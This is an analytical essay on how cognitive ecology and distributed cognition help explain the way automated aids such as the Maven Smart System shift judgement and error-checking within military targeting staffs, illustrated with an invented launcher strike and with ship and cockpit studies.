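# Cognitive ecology and human-machine decisions in military targeting

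## Targeting cycles, automated aids and forms of human control

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, finding it, attacking it and judging the result. Armed forces call this a targeting cycle because they repeat these steps throughout an operation. Many people take part, most of them far from the weapon, and they have used software to do some of the work for decades. That software now includes artificial intelligence that detects vehicles in imagery, ranks possible targets and, in some weapons, selects what to strike. An *automated aid* is any software that detects, sorts, ranks, recommends or acts on behalf of a person in the cycle. An *operator* is anyone who works with its output, including the person who approves or vetoes an attack.

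Cognitive ecology is one approach to studying how automated aids affect an operator's judgement. It treats thinking as something that happens in context, through the mutual dependence of people, tools, procedures and surroundings. Whether it suits targeting depends on how a targeting staff divides its work, which the handling of a single target is enough to illustrate.

### One launcher, followed by hand

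In this invented example, an army division expects an attack from an enemy whose truck-mounted missile launchers can reach the division's bridges and fuel depots. The launcher's times and distances are also invented, but the procedure comes from the US Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), the field manual for staffs at brigade level and above. The procedure has four functions (decide, detect, deliver, assess), which soldiers shorten to D3A.

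Deciding starts before anyone has seen a launcher. The division's intelligence officer identifies what the enemy commander cannot do without, and the staff picks from these the targets whose loss would most help the division's plan. Launchers go at the top of a ranked list. The list has to stay short because every added priority reduces the effort spent searching for the others. The division commander approves the list, along with guidance on how and when to attack each kind of target, a plan for where the sensors will look, and target selection standards.

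Those standards sort incoming reports into targets, which a unit may engage, and suspected targets, which somebody must confirm first. The criteria are how accurately the report places the object, how large it is, whether it is moving and how old the information is. In an example from the US Army, cannon artillery needs the position of an enemy battery to within 150 metres, while attack aircraft need it only to within one kilometre. The same report can therefore count as a target for one weapon and a suspected target for another. Age matters because of *dwell time*, the period for which an object of that kind normally stays in place. If the division's standard for launchers is 100 metres and 30 minutes, someone has to look again once more than 30 minutes have passed since the sighting.

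At 14:05 an intercept team picks up radio traffic typical of a launcher unit and locates it to within 800 metres, which makes it a suspected target. The collection manager, who assigns the sensors, diverts a drone from watching a road. At 14:20 its camera shows a long vehicle under netting at the edge of an orchard. One imagery analyst calls it a launcher, but another thinks it could be a fuel tanker. They ask for a second pass from a lower angle, and at 14:31 both agree they can see the arm that raises the missile.

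Next, an artillery officer who sits with the intelligence staff checks whether the vehicle is on the target list, how high it ranks and whether the report meets the standards. The vehicle is listed and the report meets the standards, so a target report goes to the fire support element, the cell that arranges attacks by artillery and aircraft. The Army requires at least eleven items in such a report, including the type of sensor, the time of the sighting, a description of the target, its location, the likely error in that location and the dwell time. Units may add more. Although the required items cover uncertainty about the object's location, none covers uncertainty about what the object is, so the possibility that it is a tanker can be lost at this step without anyone deciding to leave it out.

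Delivering involves choosing and using a means of attack. The fire support cell proposes rocket artillery, works out how many rockets are needed, and estimates the harm to a farmhouse 250 metres away. A military lawyer advises. At this point the Army separates two checks that are easily confused. *Vetting* tests whether the intelligence about a target is accurate, without considering the law. *Validation* tests whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If vetting misses a mistake about the vehicle's identity, the lawyer will be given that mistake as fact.

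The commander is the final approval authority and may delegate that power or keep it. In this case the commander has kept it for any attack near houses. The commander, who has never seen the orchard, approves the attack at 14:43 after a two-minute briefing, and the rockets land three minutes later.

Assessment begins when the drone passes over the target again. A burning vehicle shows physical damage, but the staff must judge separately whether the launcher could still fire. Judging whether the enemy's missile force as a whole has become weaker takes much longer. The staff also considers whether the rockets performed as expected and whether to recommend another attack. While the drone is studying a wreck, it is not looking for the next launcher. A unit may skip the assessment, but it then risks not knowing what its fire achieved.

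This staff has computers but no AI. The US Army uses weaponeering software to match munitions to targets, and *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) mentions a program called DCiDE that estimates collateral damage. Both are automated aids in the sense used here. The people in the orchard case still did the looking, the comparing and the arguing about the tanker themselves.

### Larger cycles, smaller cycles, and the time available

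D3A is the land force's version of something broader. When several services fight together, the US military and NATO use a joint targeting cycle, usually of six phases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the student guide for their targeting school, list them as:

1. end state and commander's objectives
2. target development and prioritisation
3. capabilities analysis
4. commander's decision and force assignment
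5. mission planning and force execution
6. assessment

In D3A, "decide" covers roughly the first four phases, "detect" and "deliver" belong mostly to the fifth, and "assess" is the sixth. The match is approximate because staffs run the phases in parallel and return to earlier ones.

The fifth phase contains a smaller, faster loop: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The radio intercept found the launcher, the drone fixed its position and tracked it, and the choice of rockets and the commander's approval made up the "target" step. The "engage" and "assess" steps followed. Most people picture this loop when they hear the word "targeting".

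Ekelhof argues that they are looking too late in the process. After attending targeting courses and exercises and speaking with more than fifty practitioners, she concluded that target selection happens largely in the second phase, well before anyone releases a weapon, and that human control is spread over the whole process. She estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting, though she presents the figure as arguable. It is consistent with the orchard case, where almost everything that determined the vehicle's fate had happened by 14:35.

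How much of this work a staff can do depends on when it learns of the target. *Deliberate* targeting deals with targets known early enough to plan for. Some are attacked at a fixed time, and others are on call, with the attack prepared in advance and the timing left open. *Dynamic* targeting deals with targets that emerge too late for the plan, either because nobody had scheduled an attack on them or because nobody expected them to be there. A missile depot in a known building would be a deliberate target. At joint headquarters, developing it might take weeks or months and fill a folder with a description, an account of how the enemy uses it, the intelligence reports behind each statement and a forecast of what its loss would change. At the tactical level, the same development may take minutes to hours.

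The launcher falls somewhere between the two categories. The staff expected launchers and had settled in advance how to attack them, but no plan included this orchard. The US Army acknowledges that the categories, which it took from joint doctrine, do not fit tactical operations neatly. It also tells staffs to process dynamic targets in the same way as planned ones, so they follow the same steps with less time for each. If the second drone pass had taken twenty minutes longer, the commander would have had to choose between waiting for a fresh look and relying on an old sighting of a vehicle that might be about to drive off.

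Slow preparation has its own risks. A target folder can be thorough when analysts finish it and wrong a year later, so the Army wants vetting and validation repeated when new intelligence comes in or the situation changes. Ekelhof warns that a NATO force could also use up its prepared targets within the first days or weeks of a war, partly because member states find it politically awkward to study the targets of countries they are not fighting. After that, the force would mostly be reacting to events, and commanders would want many new targets from a process designed to take months. Software that finds and ranks objects quickly would be most attractive then.

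### Decision support, autonomous weapons and three forms of control

Automated aids enter the cycle in two main ways. A *decision-support system* produces an output that a person may accept or reject before anyone uses force, such as a box around a vehicle in an image, a ranked list, or a proposed match of weapon to target. The best-known case is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and support targeting. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This is in substance the US definition, which Deveraux (2026) starts from in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph. He notes that states have struggled to agree on an international definition.

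A decision aid and an autonomous weapon may run the same software and differ in where the output goes. An image classifier, for example, could draw a box on an analyst's screen or steer a circling munition.

Control over an engagement usually takes one of three forms, and the common shorthand places the human in, on or out of "the loop":

- A person approves each engagement (in the loop). The drone's software marks the launcher, and nothing happens until the commander says yes.
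- A person supervises and can stop it (on the loop). A circling munition identifies the launcher and begins its attack, while an operator watches the video with a hand near the abort button.
- The weapon selects its target after activation, with nobody watching (out of the loop). An operator sends the munition to search a block of countryside for launchers, and hears nothing more from it.

A supervised weapon can still be autonomous, since it needs no further human act to fire. Supervision adds the chance to stop it from firing, and the value of that chance depends on how many seconds it lasts and what the supervisor can see. The familiar examples are the air defence systems Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome, which can each search for, track and engage incoming threats on their own. Ekelhof leaves them out of her analysis because self-defence of this kind allows no elaborate targeting process.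 Armies have used a crude form of unsupervised weapon, the landmine, for generations, and Deveraux counts it among the precedents for handing part of the act of killing to a device.

Deveraux thinks the loop vocabulary is misleading. In his view, a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He cites Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer and former AI ethics chief, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux wants policymakers to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and instead specify who may launch such a weapon, with what training, under what restrictions and with what accountability.

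He has a point. The limits set before launch, such as the search area, the types of target and the length of the flight, are real human decisions, and choosing them carefully may protect more people than a hurried veto at the end. But his argument explains where responsibility lies better than it explains what people know when they decide. An operator who launches a munition at 14:00 cannot know that a family will park a tanker in the orchard at 14:40. Someone approving the strike at 14:43 might know it, if the picture on the screen is good and there is time to look at it. Both people are "in the loop", but that description leaves out most of what one would want to know about either of them.

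### Four functions that a machine can take over

The loop vocabulary also describes only the end of the process, and most of the orchard case took place earlier. A more useful scheme comes from the study of cockpits, control rooms and other workplaces where people share tasks with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give designers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each can be set separately anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, whereas the loop vocabulary gives the whole system a single setting.

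Applied to the launcher, the scheme looks like this.

| Function | The launcher by hand | The launcher with an automated aid |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The collection manager moves a drone to the orchard | Software redirects the drone as soon as the intercept arrives |
| Analysing information | Two analysts compare the image with what they know of launchers, disagree, and ask for another pass | A classifier labels the vehicle a launcher, gives the label a score and links it to the intercept |
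| Selecting a decision | The fire support cell compares weapons and proposes rockets | Software puts the launcher at the top of a queue and proposes a rocket battery |
| Acting | The commander approves and the battery fires | The commander approves and the battery fires |

The bottom row is the same in both columns. Both cases count as having a human in the loop, and both involve a decision-support system at most. But the tasks in the first three rows have passed almost completely from people to machines, and the commander who gives approval at the end may be the first person to consider the vehicle.

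The degree of automation also matters within a row. Parasuraman and colleagues use a ten-level scale. At the first level the human does everything, at the second the computer offers a full set of alternatives, and further up it suggests a single option. A commander who sees four ways of dealing with the orchard, including waiting for another drone pass, faces a different decision from one who sees a rocket battery and a button, even though both are free to refuse.

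The right-hand column has fewer people than the left-hand one, and their work is different too. According to the 2000 paper, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and it can place new demands for coordination on the operator. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) describes army staffs that use AI as spending less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means, deciding what matters and judging how much risk to accept. This could be a gain, because people who no longer have to match intercepts to images by hand may have more attention left for the farmhouse. But they need something to test the picture against. In the manual case, the staff had this almost by accident, because an analyst had looked at the netting and thought of a tanker, and the commander could have telephoned that analyst. If a classifier examined the netting instead, there may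 be nobody to call, and the doubt may be recorded only as a score, or not at all.

Well before 14:43, people had narrowed the commander's choice to a yes or a no through the list, the standards, the sensor plan and the briefing. An automated aid takes over part of that preparation and speeds it up. What does a person decide when other people and machines have prepared the choice?

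## Why cognition can belong to a system and not only to a person

By the time a commander says yes or no, a staff has already done most of the thinking behind the answer. *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), by the cognitive anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, is the best-known account of how a group can think like this. It draws on his study of navigation teams on US Navy ships. In 1984 Hutchins was a civilian scientist in a Navy laboratory, free to choose his own subject, and he went aboard to study how individuals think outside the laboratory. After his first spell at sea, he realised how much it mattered that several people shared the thinking.

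Hutchins concluded that a group can have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing its members. His work led to *distributed cognition*, an approach that studies remembering, inferring and deciding as processes spread over people and artefacts.

### Fixing a ship's position

On the open sea, one person can usually navigate alone. Near land, there is too much for one person to do in the time available, so a team of about five takes over. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* summarises the routine Hutchins recorded there, a "fix cycle" that the team repeats every few minutes.

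Sailors called bearing takers begin the process by looking through telescopic sights called alidades. One of them lines up a hairline with a landmark, such as a lighthouse, and reads its direction off a scale as three digits. The sailor speaks the digits into a telephone circuit, and a crew member called the recorder writes them in a log. The plotter, who stands beside the recorder, turns the digits back into a direction and draws a line through the lighthouse on the chart. The ship must be somewhere on that line. The point where it crosses lines from other landmarks gives the position that the officer directing the ship relies on.

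The lighthouse's direction has existed as the angle of a sight, a spoken number, a written number and a pencil line. Each is a *representation*, meaning anything that stands for a state of the world and that people or machines pass on or transform. The spoken number is lost at once unless somebody is listening. The written number stays in the log, where anyone near the recorder can read it. The pencil line makes mistakes easier to spot, because the plotter can compare it with other lines by eye. No step is hard for the person who performs it, but the steps, done in the right order, compute the ship's position.

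Suppose a bearing taker says 128 degrees and the recorder hears 138. If the lighthouse is two kilometres away, the plotter's line will miss the ship by about 350 metres (2,000 × sin 10°). With only one other line on the chart, the two would still cross at a point and the error wouldn't show, so the team always plots three. Three lines rarely meet exactly, so they enclose a small triangle, and a bad bearing makes the triangle larger. The plotter can then see that something is wrong, but not yet which bearing caused it.

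For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships and recorded some of them. They found surprisingly many errors, but the teams caught and corrected almost all of them. Someone who saw only the finished positions would have thought the work nearly faultless.

Seifert and Hutchins argue that to catch an error, a person must be able to see or hear it, know enough to recognise it, have attention to spare, and think about the work in a way that makes the error apparent. The bearing takers often failed to meet the last condition. They treated the job as reading a meter, and passed on numbers they would have found implausible had they thought of them as directions. Seifert and Hutchins suggest replacing their partial scale with a display of the full 360-degree circle.

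The plotter was better placed to notice errors, partly because of the order in which sailors learn the jobs. Novices begin by taking bearings and move on to recording and plotting, so the person who notices a strange bearing has usually taken bearings and knows how they go wrong. Nobody seems to have planned this. Some ships also appoint an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watches the others and does none of the calculating. This leaves one fewer person to do the work and may let more errors happen, but the evaluator is free to notice them. When everyone is busy, errors become more frequent and fewer people have time to look for them.

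Hutchins ran computer simulations of groups of small neural networks that communicated with one another, and found that more communication was not always better. The findings from the ships are observational. They explain how a team can catch mistakes, but not how much each arrangement contributes. Measuring that would take an experiment that removed one arrangement at a time.

### Landing speeds

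Engineers shape an airliner's wing for fast flight, and alone it would not produce enough lift at low speed. Before landing, the crew extends slats and flaps, panels on the front and back edges that enlarge the wing. Each setting has a minimum speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. The crew cannot extend everything early to be safe, because fast-moving air strains the panels. So they need to know several speeds during one of the busiest parts of the flight.

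In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins follows these numbers through the cockpit of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while the crew still has time, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a panel, 121,600 pounds in the example. The pilot then finds the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet and places it where both pilots can see it. The card lists minimum speeds of 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128 knots with the flaps at 40. Nobody has to calculate anything, because the card for the right weight already lists the right speeds.

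One pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small markers called speed bugs to those values on the rims of their own airspeed dials. Later, as the aircraft slows, the needle moves back towards the first bug. The pilot flying calls for the next flap or slat setting, and the other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle.

| Form of the speeds | Who uses it | How long it lasts | How a mistake can come to light |
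|---|---|---|---|
| Printed card | Both pilots | The whole approach | The weight on the card does not match the weight on the panel just above it |
| Spoken values | The pilot flying, who repeats them | Only while someone is speaking | The repeated value is different |
| Speed bugs on two dials | Each pilot, on his or her own dial | Until somebody moves them | The dials disagree with each other or with the card during the landing checklist |
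| Spoken deviation, such as "plus four" | The pilot flying, whose eyes are busy elsewhere | Only while someone is speaking | The pilot flying looks at the dial |

Speed bugs let a pilot look at whether a needle has reached a mark instead of recalling one number, reading another and comparing them. The speeds are still available in the cockpit when they are needed, but looking has replaced much of the remembering. Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the bugs a memory aid, as people usually do, because they don't improve the pilots' own memories.

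Pilots also found a use for the dial that its designers had not planned. An orange pointer marks the target speed on final approach, and the non-flying pilot must speak up if the airspeed differs from the target by more than five knots. The pointer's base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle touches any part of it, the speed is within limits and the pilot doesn't have to calculate the difference.

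The cockpit's checks have a weakness that the ship's do not. The ship's three bearings come from separate sightings of separate landmarks, so when the lines nearly meet, each supports the others. In the cockpit, the card, the spoken values and the bugs all depend on one weight figure, so their agreement is evidence that the crew copied correctly but little evidence that the weight is right. If the panel shows the wrong weight, they will all agree and all be wrong, and the crew's best remaining protection is a pilot who feels that 227 knots is an odd speed for this aircraft.

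Hutchins's description, which he calls stylised, follows an airline's operations manual and is supported by more than 100 flights he made as an observer. He never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. The description is therefore good evidence of what crews do, but weaker evidence of how often the cross-checks catch a real mistake.

### Where to draw the boundary

Hutchins studied the card and the bugs as part of the cognitive process, not as surroundings to the pilot's memory. *Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000), written for designers of computer systems, sets out two principles that explain this choice. First, the unit of analysis, the thing under study, includes whatever plays a working part in the process, whether or not it is inside a person's head. Second, many kinds of mechanism may play such a part, so a pilot's recall, a spoken number and the position of a plastic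 marker can all belong to one act of remembering.

Almost everything affects everything else a little, which leaves the question of where the system ends. Hutchins (2001), in *Cognition, Distributed*, borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's rule that the boundary should be drawn so that it does not leave things inexplicable. He adds that this usually means drawing it where little information passes.

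The two pieces of advice can conflict, as Blomberg's criticism of the navigation study shows. The telephone circuit between the bearing takers and the recorder carries only a few digits at a time, so a boundary based on the amount of traffic would split the team in two. Blomberg takes this as a reason to doubt that the team is a single cognitive system. But an investigator who studied only one side of the telephone circuit could not explain why a line on the chart was 350 metres off. Bateson's rule is the better guide, and it makes the boundary depend on what one wants to explain. A clerk who sends a targeting staff one database entry a year adds almost no traffic, but belongs in the study if that entry put a building on the target list.

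A second example from ship navigation shows what goes wrong when the boundary is too tight. Navigators often need a ship's speed from the distance it has covered. A nautical mile is about 2,025 yards, so

speed in knots = (yards ÷ 2,025) × (60 ÷ minutes).

When the time is three minutes, the speed in knots is almost exactly the number of yards divided by 100, so an experienced navigator who hears "1,500 yards in three minutes" can say "15 knots" at once. There is no such shortcut for 4,000 yards in seven minutes, so the navigator uses a nomogram, a sheet with logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. The logarithmic scales turn multiplying and dividing into adding and subtracting lengths. The navigator lays a straight edge across the two known values and reads the answer, about 17 knots, where the edge crosses the speed scale.

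Hutchins distinguishes the skill needed to use a tool from the computation that the person and the tool achieve together. The navigator only lines up an edge and reads a scale. The distinction matters for automated aids because an analyst who accepts a classifier's label may not have told a missile launcher from a fuel tanker, and a correct label is no evidence that the analyst could tell them apart.

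The nomogram also spreads the work over time, because its designer solved much of the problem years before the ship sailed. The speed bugs do this over half an hour, and a target list can do it over months. In each case, someone acting under pressure depends on earlier work by people who may no longer be available to answer questions.

### What cognitive ecology adds

Hutchins later named the wider subject *cognitive ecology*. Tribble and Sutton quote his term for the larger unit of analysis, the "cultural/cognitive ecosystem". The idea has three main sources. The first is James Gibson's ecological psychology, which studied perception as a relation between an organism and its surroundings. The second is Bateson's "ecology of mind". The third is Soviet activity theory, whose best-known figure, Lev Vygotsky, held that every higher mental function appears first between people and later within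 one person.

Cognitive ecology studies systems in which the parts depend on each other to be useful. *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) gives the example of a queue. People stand in a line, a counter marks where service happens, and everyone present reads the line as the order of arrival, so nobody has to remember who came first. Without the counter, the line is only a row of people. If newcomers cannot read it as a queue, they will not join at the back and the order is lost.

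The same thing happens on a flight deck within a few seconds. Hutchins and his colleagues fitted eye trackers to two pilots in a Boeing 787 simulator as they entered a route into the flight computer. The first officer read the next leg aloud from a chart, eyes moving along the printed path, while the captain looked at the blank space on the screen where the next waypoint would go. The first officer's words had directed the captain's attention to a different object, so the two were ready to check the entry together. Hutchins thinks this kind of coordination affects how likely a crew is to notice an error. Redesigning the screen or having the first officer read the chart silently might disrupt it, even though neither would look like a change to a safety check.

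Hollan and colleagues describe what pilots lost when manufacturers replaced the round airspeed dial with a digital strip. The strip still showed airspeed but lacked features of the dial that pilots had been using. Pilots rarely thought of speed as a number. They saw the needle in a region of the dial between two markers, called bugs, and knew from that which flap setting they needed. The designers had reproduced the instrument's official function without knowing how pilots used it. Boeing later put a digital copy of the old dial into its 737-700. Hollan and colleagues thought this was probably better than the strips, but wondered why nobody had managed to make a strip that worked as well.

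Changing one element can therefore alter the work of people whose own tools and instructions stay the same. A change of people can have the same effect. Pilots who fly several types of aircraft sometimes carry the habits of one cockpit into another, where the instruments no longer prompt the right action. In a targeting staff, a faster classifier may change how many cases reach the lawyer in an hour, even if the lawyer's instructions stay the same.

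### Does the system really think?

Hutchins says that a navigation team perceives, remembers, detects errors and can even suffer from confirmation bias, and Blomberg notes that he denies using these words as metaphors. This goes further than the claims so far, which could be true even if only people had minds and everything else were equipment. The argument starts from cognitive science's explanation of an individual mind as a process that creates, transforms and passes on representations. A navigation team does this too, and an observer can watch it happen. If that is what makes a process cognitive, then the team's process is cognitive.

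Critics have mostly disputed the "if". The philosopher Ronald Giere accepts "distributed cognition" as a technical term and is willing to call the navigation team a cognitive system, because it repeatedly produces knowledge of where the ship is. He denies that the system therefore knows or believes anything. He places the knowledge in the heads of the plotter and perhaps one or two others, not in the chart. This seems right, and it takes little away from the ship study, because an investigator can still ask how the plotter came to know the position and where a wrong digit entered.

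Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to a different step, arguing that a tool does not become part of a mind just because someone's mind is coupled to it, however closely the two work together. They hold that the processes with the marks of genuine cognition happen to occur only in brains, and that distributed cognition is better understood as a theory of "naturally occurring computation". Robert Rupert similarly holds that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but stays inside the person. Hutchins can reply that the study of a process should follow its working parts and need not start with the brain. This defends his choice of what to study, but it does not show that a speed card is part of a mind.

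A designer or investigator does not have to settle the matter. Even if Rupert is right, a useful study of a pilot must include things outside the pilot's mind, such as the card, the bugs and the other pilot, because the pilot's thinking depends on them.

Blomberg doubts whether the whole system is an agent. He asks why a science of the mind, rather than social science, should study a ship's bridge, and concludes that the strongest reason would be that the system is a kind of agent. Hutchins seems to need this claim but has not established it, since what the team's members do and say to each other may fully explain its behaviour. Blomberg tentatively suggests that a group might qualify as an agent if it computes with representations that none of its members has. By that test, a staff using a neural network would come closer than Hutchins's navigators, since nobody on the staff thinks in the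 network's internal values. But this would be a strange way to qualify as an agent, and it gives no reason to move responsibility for an attack away from the people who built, bought, used and approved the system.

Blomberg limits his own criticism. He finds it unproblematic to follow representations through the system if the purpose is to understand a particular workplace and what information technology might do there, and an analysis of targeting needs no more than that.

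### Objections that do reach the method

A less dramatic but more troublesome criticism is that the new use of "cognition" is arbitrary or redundant, because social science already has ways to study organisations. Graham Button and Bruno Latour both gave grounds for this view in their reviews of *Cognition in the Wild*. The criticism has some merit, since an accident investigator could trace a wrong bearing to the telephone without using the word. The approach is worth using only if it makes people look at details that a study of procedures or personalities would miss, such as the width of a pointer or the fact that a plotter used to take bearings. Hutchins's studies do this well, but a diagram with arrows between boxes labelled "human" and "AI" doesn't.

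Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who study how people use computers, think the approach suits highly structured systems with a clear goal. A ship's navigation team wants the correct position, and everyone can agree on what an error is. A targeting staff may want speed, accuracy, few civilian deaths and a full list of targets, and these goals can conflict. Tracing the information will show how the staff traded these goals against each other, but someone still has to judge which trades were acceptable.

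The most serious limit, which Hutchins himself stated in 2013, is that distributed cognition is a way of looking at all cognition and makes no empirical claims, so no experiment could prove or disprove it. Wachowski (2021), in *Ekologia poznawcza jako tradycja badawcza w kognitywistyce*, similarly presents cognitive ecology as a research tradition, within which people carry out particular studies. Anyone who applies the approach to targeting, as Pfaff does, cannot cite it as evidence that an automated aid makes a staff better or worse. The approach can suggest specific hypotheses, for instance that a staff will mistake more tankers for launchers if the person checking the label cannot see the picture. Experiments and accident records could disprove such a hypothesis.

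## How an automated aid redistributes the work of a targeting staff

The US Army's targeting manual lists 26 roles in the D3A cycle. Pfaff, a retired army colonel who directs research at the US Army War College, reduces them to seven so he can ask what each contributes, who uses that contribution and which parts of the role software could do. Over four years he watched the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, experiment with AI in its targeting.

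### Who does what, and who depends on whom

The table follows Pfaff's account of the staff. Its last column groups the software tasks he names by the function they mostly belong to.

| Function | What people do and produce | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The commander sets objectives. The intelligence officer analyses the threat, and the operations officer fits the targets to the movement of friendly troops. The fire support coordinator chairs the group that writes the target list, the attack guidance and the selection standards. A legal adviser reviews the result. | Suggesting what the enemy may be doing and how to respond |
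| Detect | The intelligence officer and the collection manager assign sensors to answer the commander's priority questions. The operations officer manages the timing. | Proposing where to look next, watching the feeds, detecting and classifying objects, matching reports |
| Deliver | The operations officer directs the weapons, and the fire support coordinator keeps attacks from interfering with one another. The commander or a delegate approves. | Ranking engagements and recommending options |
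| Assess | The intelligence officer leads the damage assessment. The plans officer or an assessment group adds the views of the operations and fires staff and passes the findings back to "decide". | Updating the estimate as new data arrive |

Nothing in the last column belongs to the legal adviser, but the adviser now reviews a case that software has partly assembled.

Pfaff describes three ways these people depend on one another, using terms from James Thompson's 1967 book *Organizations in Action*. Dependence is *pooled* when people work separately and somebody combines the results. For example, specialists in signals, imagery and human sources each supply a stream of intelligence for a single estimate. Software that combines data suits this arrangement well, provided the streams are independent. If a human source got the information from somebody who had seen the imagery, the estimate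 has less support than it appears to.

Dependence is *sequential* when one person cannot start until another has finished. Nobody can attack a target until somebody has detected it, so faster detection helps little if the fire support cell already has more targets than it can handle.

Dependence is *reciprocal* when each side's work keeps changing what the other must do. A rocket battery cannot keep firing unless the supply staff bring more rockets, and what the battery fires at determines what the staff must bring next. Software that ranks targets without data on how many rockets are left will recommend attacks that the battery cannot make. The Pentagon seems to have faced a version of this problem. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the war with Iran had highlighted the need for a better view of munitions stocks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

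Pfaff illustrates the difference AI makes with the example of a group of armoured vehicles in a contested valley. A pattern-recognition model flags that the vehicles are too far apart for defence and too irregularly spaced for attack. Soldiers in the operations centre wonder whether the vehicles are a feint or are protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They adjust the model to search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation, and the model revises its output as evidence comes in. Without AI, separate staff sections would hold the data on signals, supply movements and imagery. They would have to review it by hand, remember similar cases, and compare notes through calls and briefings while the enemy moved.

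Pfaff acknowledges that the staff without AI in his comparison is a straw man. Real staffs already have networks, databases and planning software, so the comparison shows where the work moves but not how much time a staff would save.

### How data moves through the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, according to Newsmax. The Maven Smart System that grew out of it now covers most of the targeting cycle. The government owns the software and Palantir develops it, as Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports. A detailed account of its early use comes from Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. She leaves out much about the system itself because the military still uses it, so any public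 outline is incomplete. The path of the data looks roughly like this:

1. Data arrive from more than 179 feeds, a figure that the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson gave in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). They include intelligence reports, drone video and satellite images.
2. Software brings the feeds together and shows friendly forces and possible targets on one map.
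3. Computer-vision algorithms, which the users select, mark objects in the images for an analyst to review.
4. The analyst sends likely targets on, through the same software, to the people who choose among them.
5. Software weighs the available weapons and offers the commander options, as a Pentagon official showed in a demonstration that Newsmax describes.
6. The request goes up the chain of command. If the commander approves it, the target data go digitally to the unit that will fire.

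Maven can also store the damage assessment after the attack. According to the Department of War, a rocket-artillery unit in a recent exercise received targeting data through Maven while it practised loading and deploying a launcher from a transport aircraft.

Pfaff describes one way to do the second step, in which a staff creates a digital record for each person, place or thing and files every report about it there. Current sensor reports sit on top of data that change slowly, such as maps and long-standing intelligence. A mistake in a slow-changing record can therefore affect every later target that relies on that record, even after the person who made the entry has changed jobs.

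Maven also adjusts what each user sees according to role and security clearance. This lets American staffs share a picture with allies without showing them everything. But two people discussing the same target may be looking at different evidence, and the one who has less may not know what is missing. Probasco also does not explain whether a classifier's uncertainty about an object is passed along with it from the analyst to the commander.

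Computer vision finds objects in pictures, whereas language models, which came later, can summarise reports and answer questions typed in ordinary words. Newsmax credits these abilities with opening Maven to a much wider range of users. Terrill reports defence officials as saying that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day, and Manson links language models to a fivefold rise in the number of targets Maven can process. According to people cited in Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu*, analysts have also passed satellite and drone images from Maven to language models for analysis.

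These models make checking harder in one respect. Pfaff points out that an analyst can check a classifier's identification of a tank by looking at the image, but nobody can find out beforehand whether a language model's plan will work. He adds that Donovan, a planning program from Scale AI, has no means of calculating distances or movement rates, so its figures for them would be guesses. The staff could not tell from the screen whether a march time had been guessed or calculated.

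Claude, made by Anthropic, was the first language model in Maven that the public knew much about. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 because the company refused to allow Claude's use in fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and then declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to finish moving this work within weeks. Kurir's sources say that some systems still had Claude in late September, after the original deadline, and that the Pentagon confirmed the end of its use in early October.

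Accounts of the replacement differ. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) names only OpenAI. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS about models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and others that users can host themselves, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. In the same interview, covered in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, he said the change had not disrupted operations. Sankar is well placed to know which models Maven uses, but his company supplies the system.

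Replacing a model can leave the staff with something to relearn, even if the technical change goes smoothly. An analyst who has used one model for six months may know that it confuses two types of radar, or that its stated confidence is highest when a report is old, but the next model will have different weaknesses.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco makes the best-known claim about Maven, that the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the Iraq War's time-critical targeting cell with far fewer people. She writes that the corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in American history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

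She gives no source for the comparison and no measure of performance. Her research team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the project and shared data from Maven. This was a reasonable way to study her subject, how the corps and its suppliers built the system. But a reader cannot tell whether the comparison came from records, a test or an estimate someone gave in an interview.

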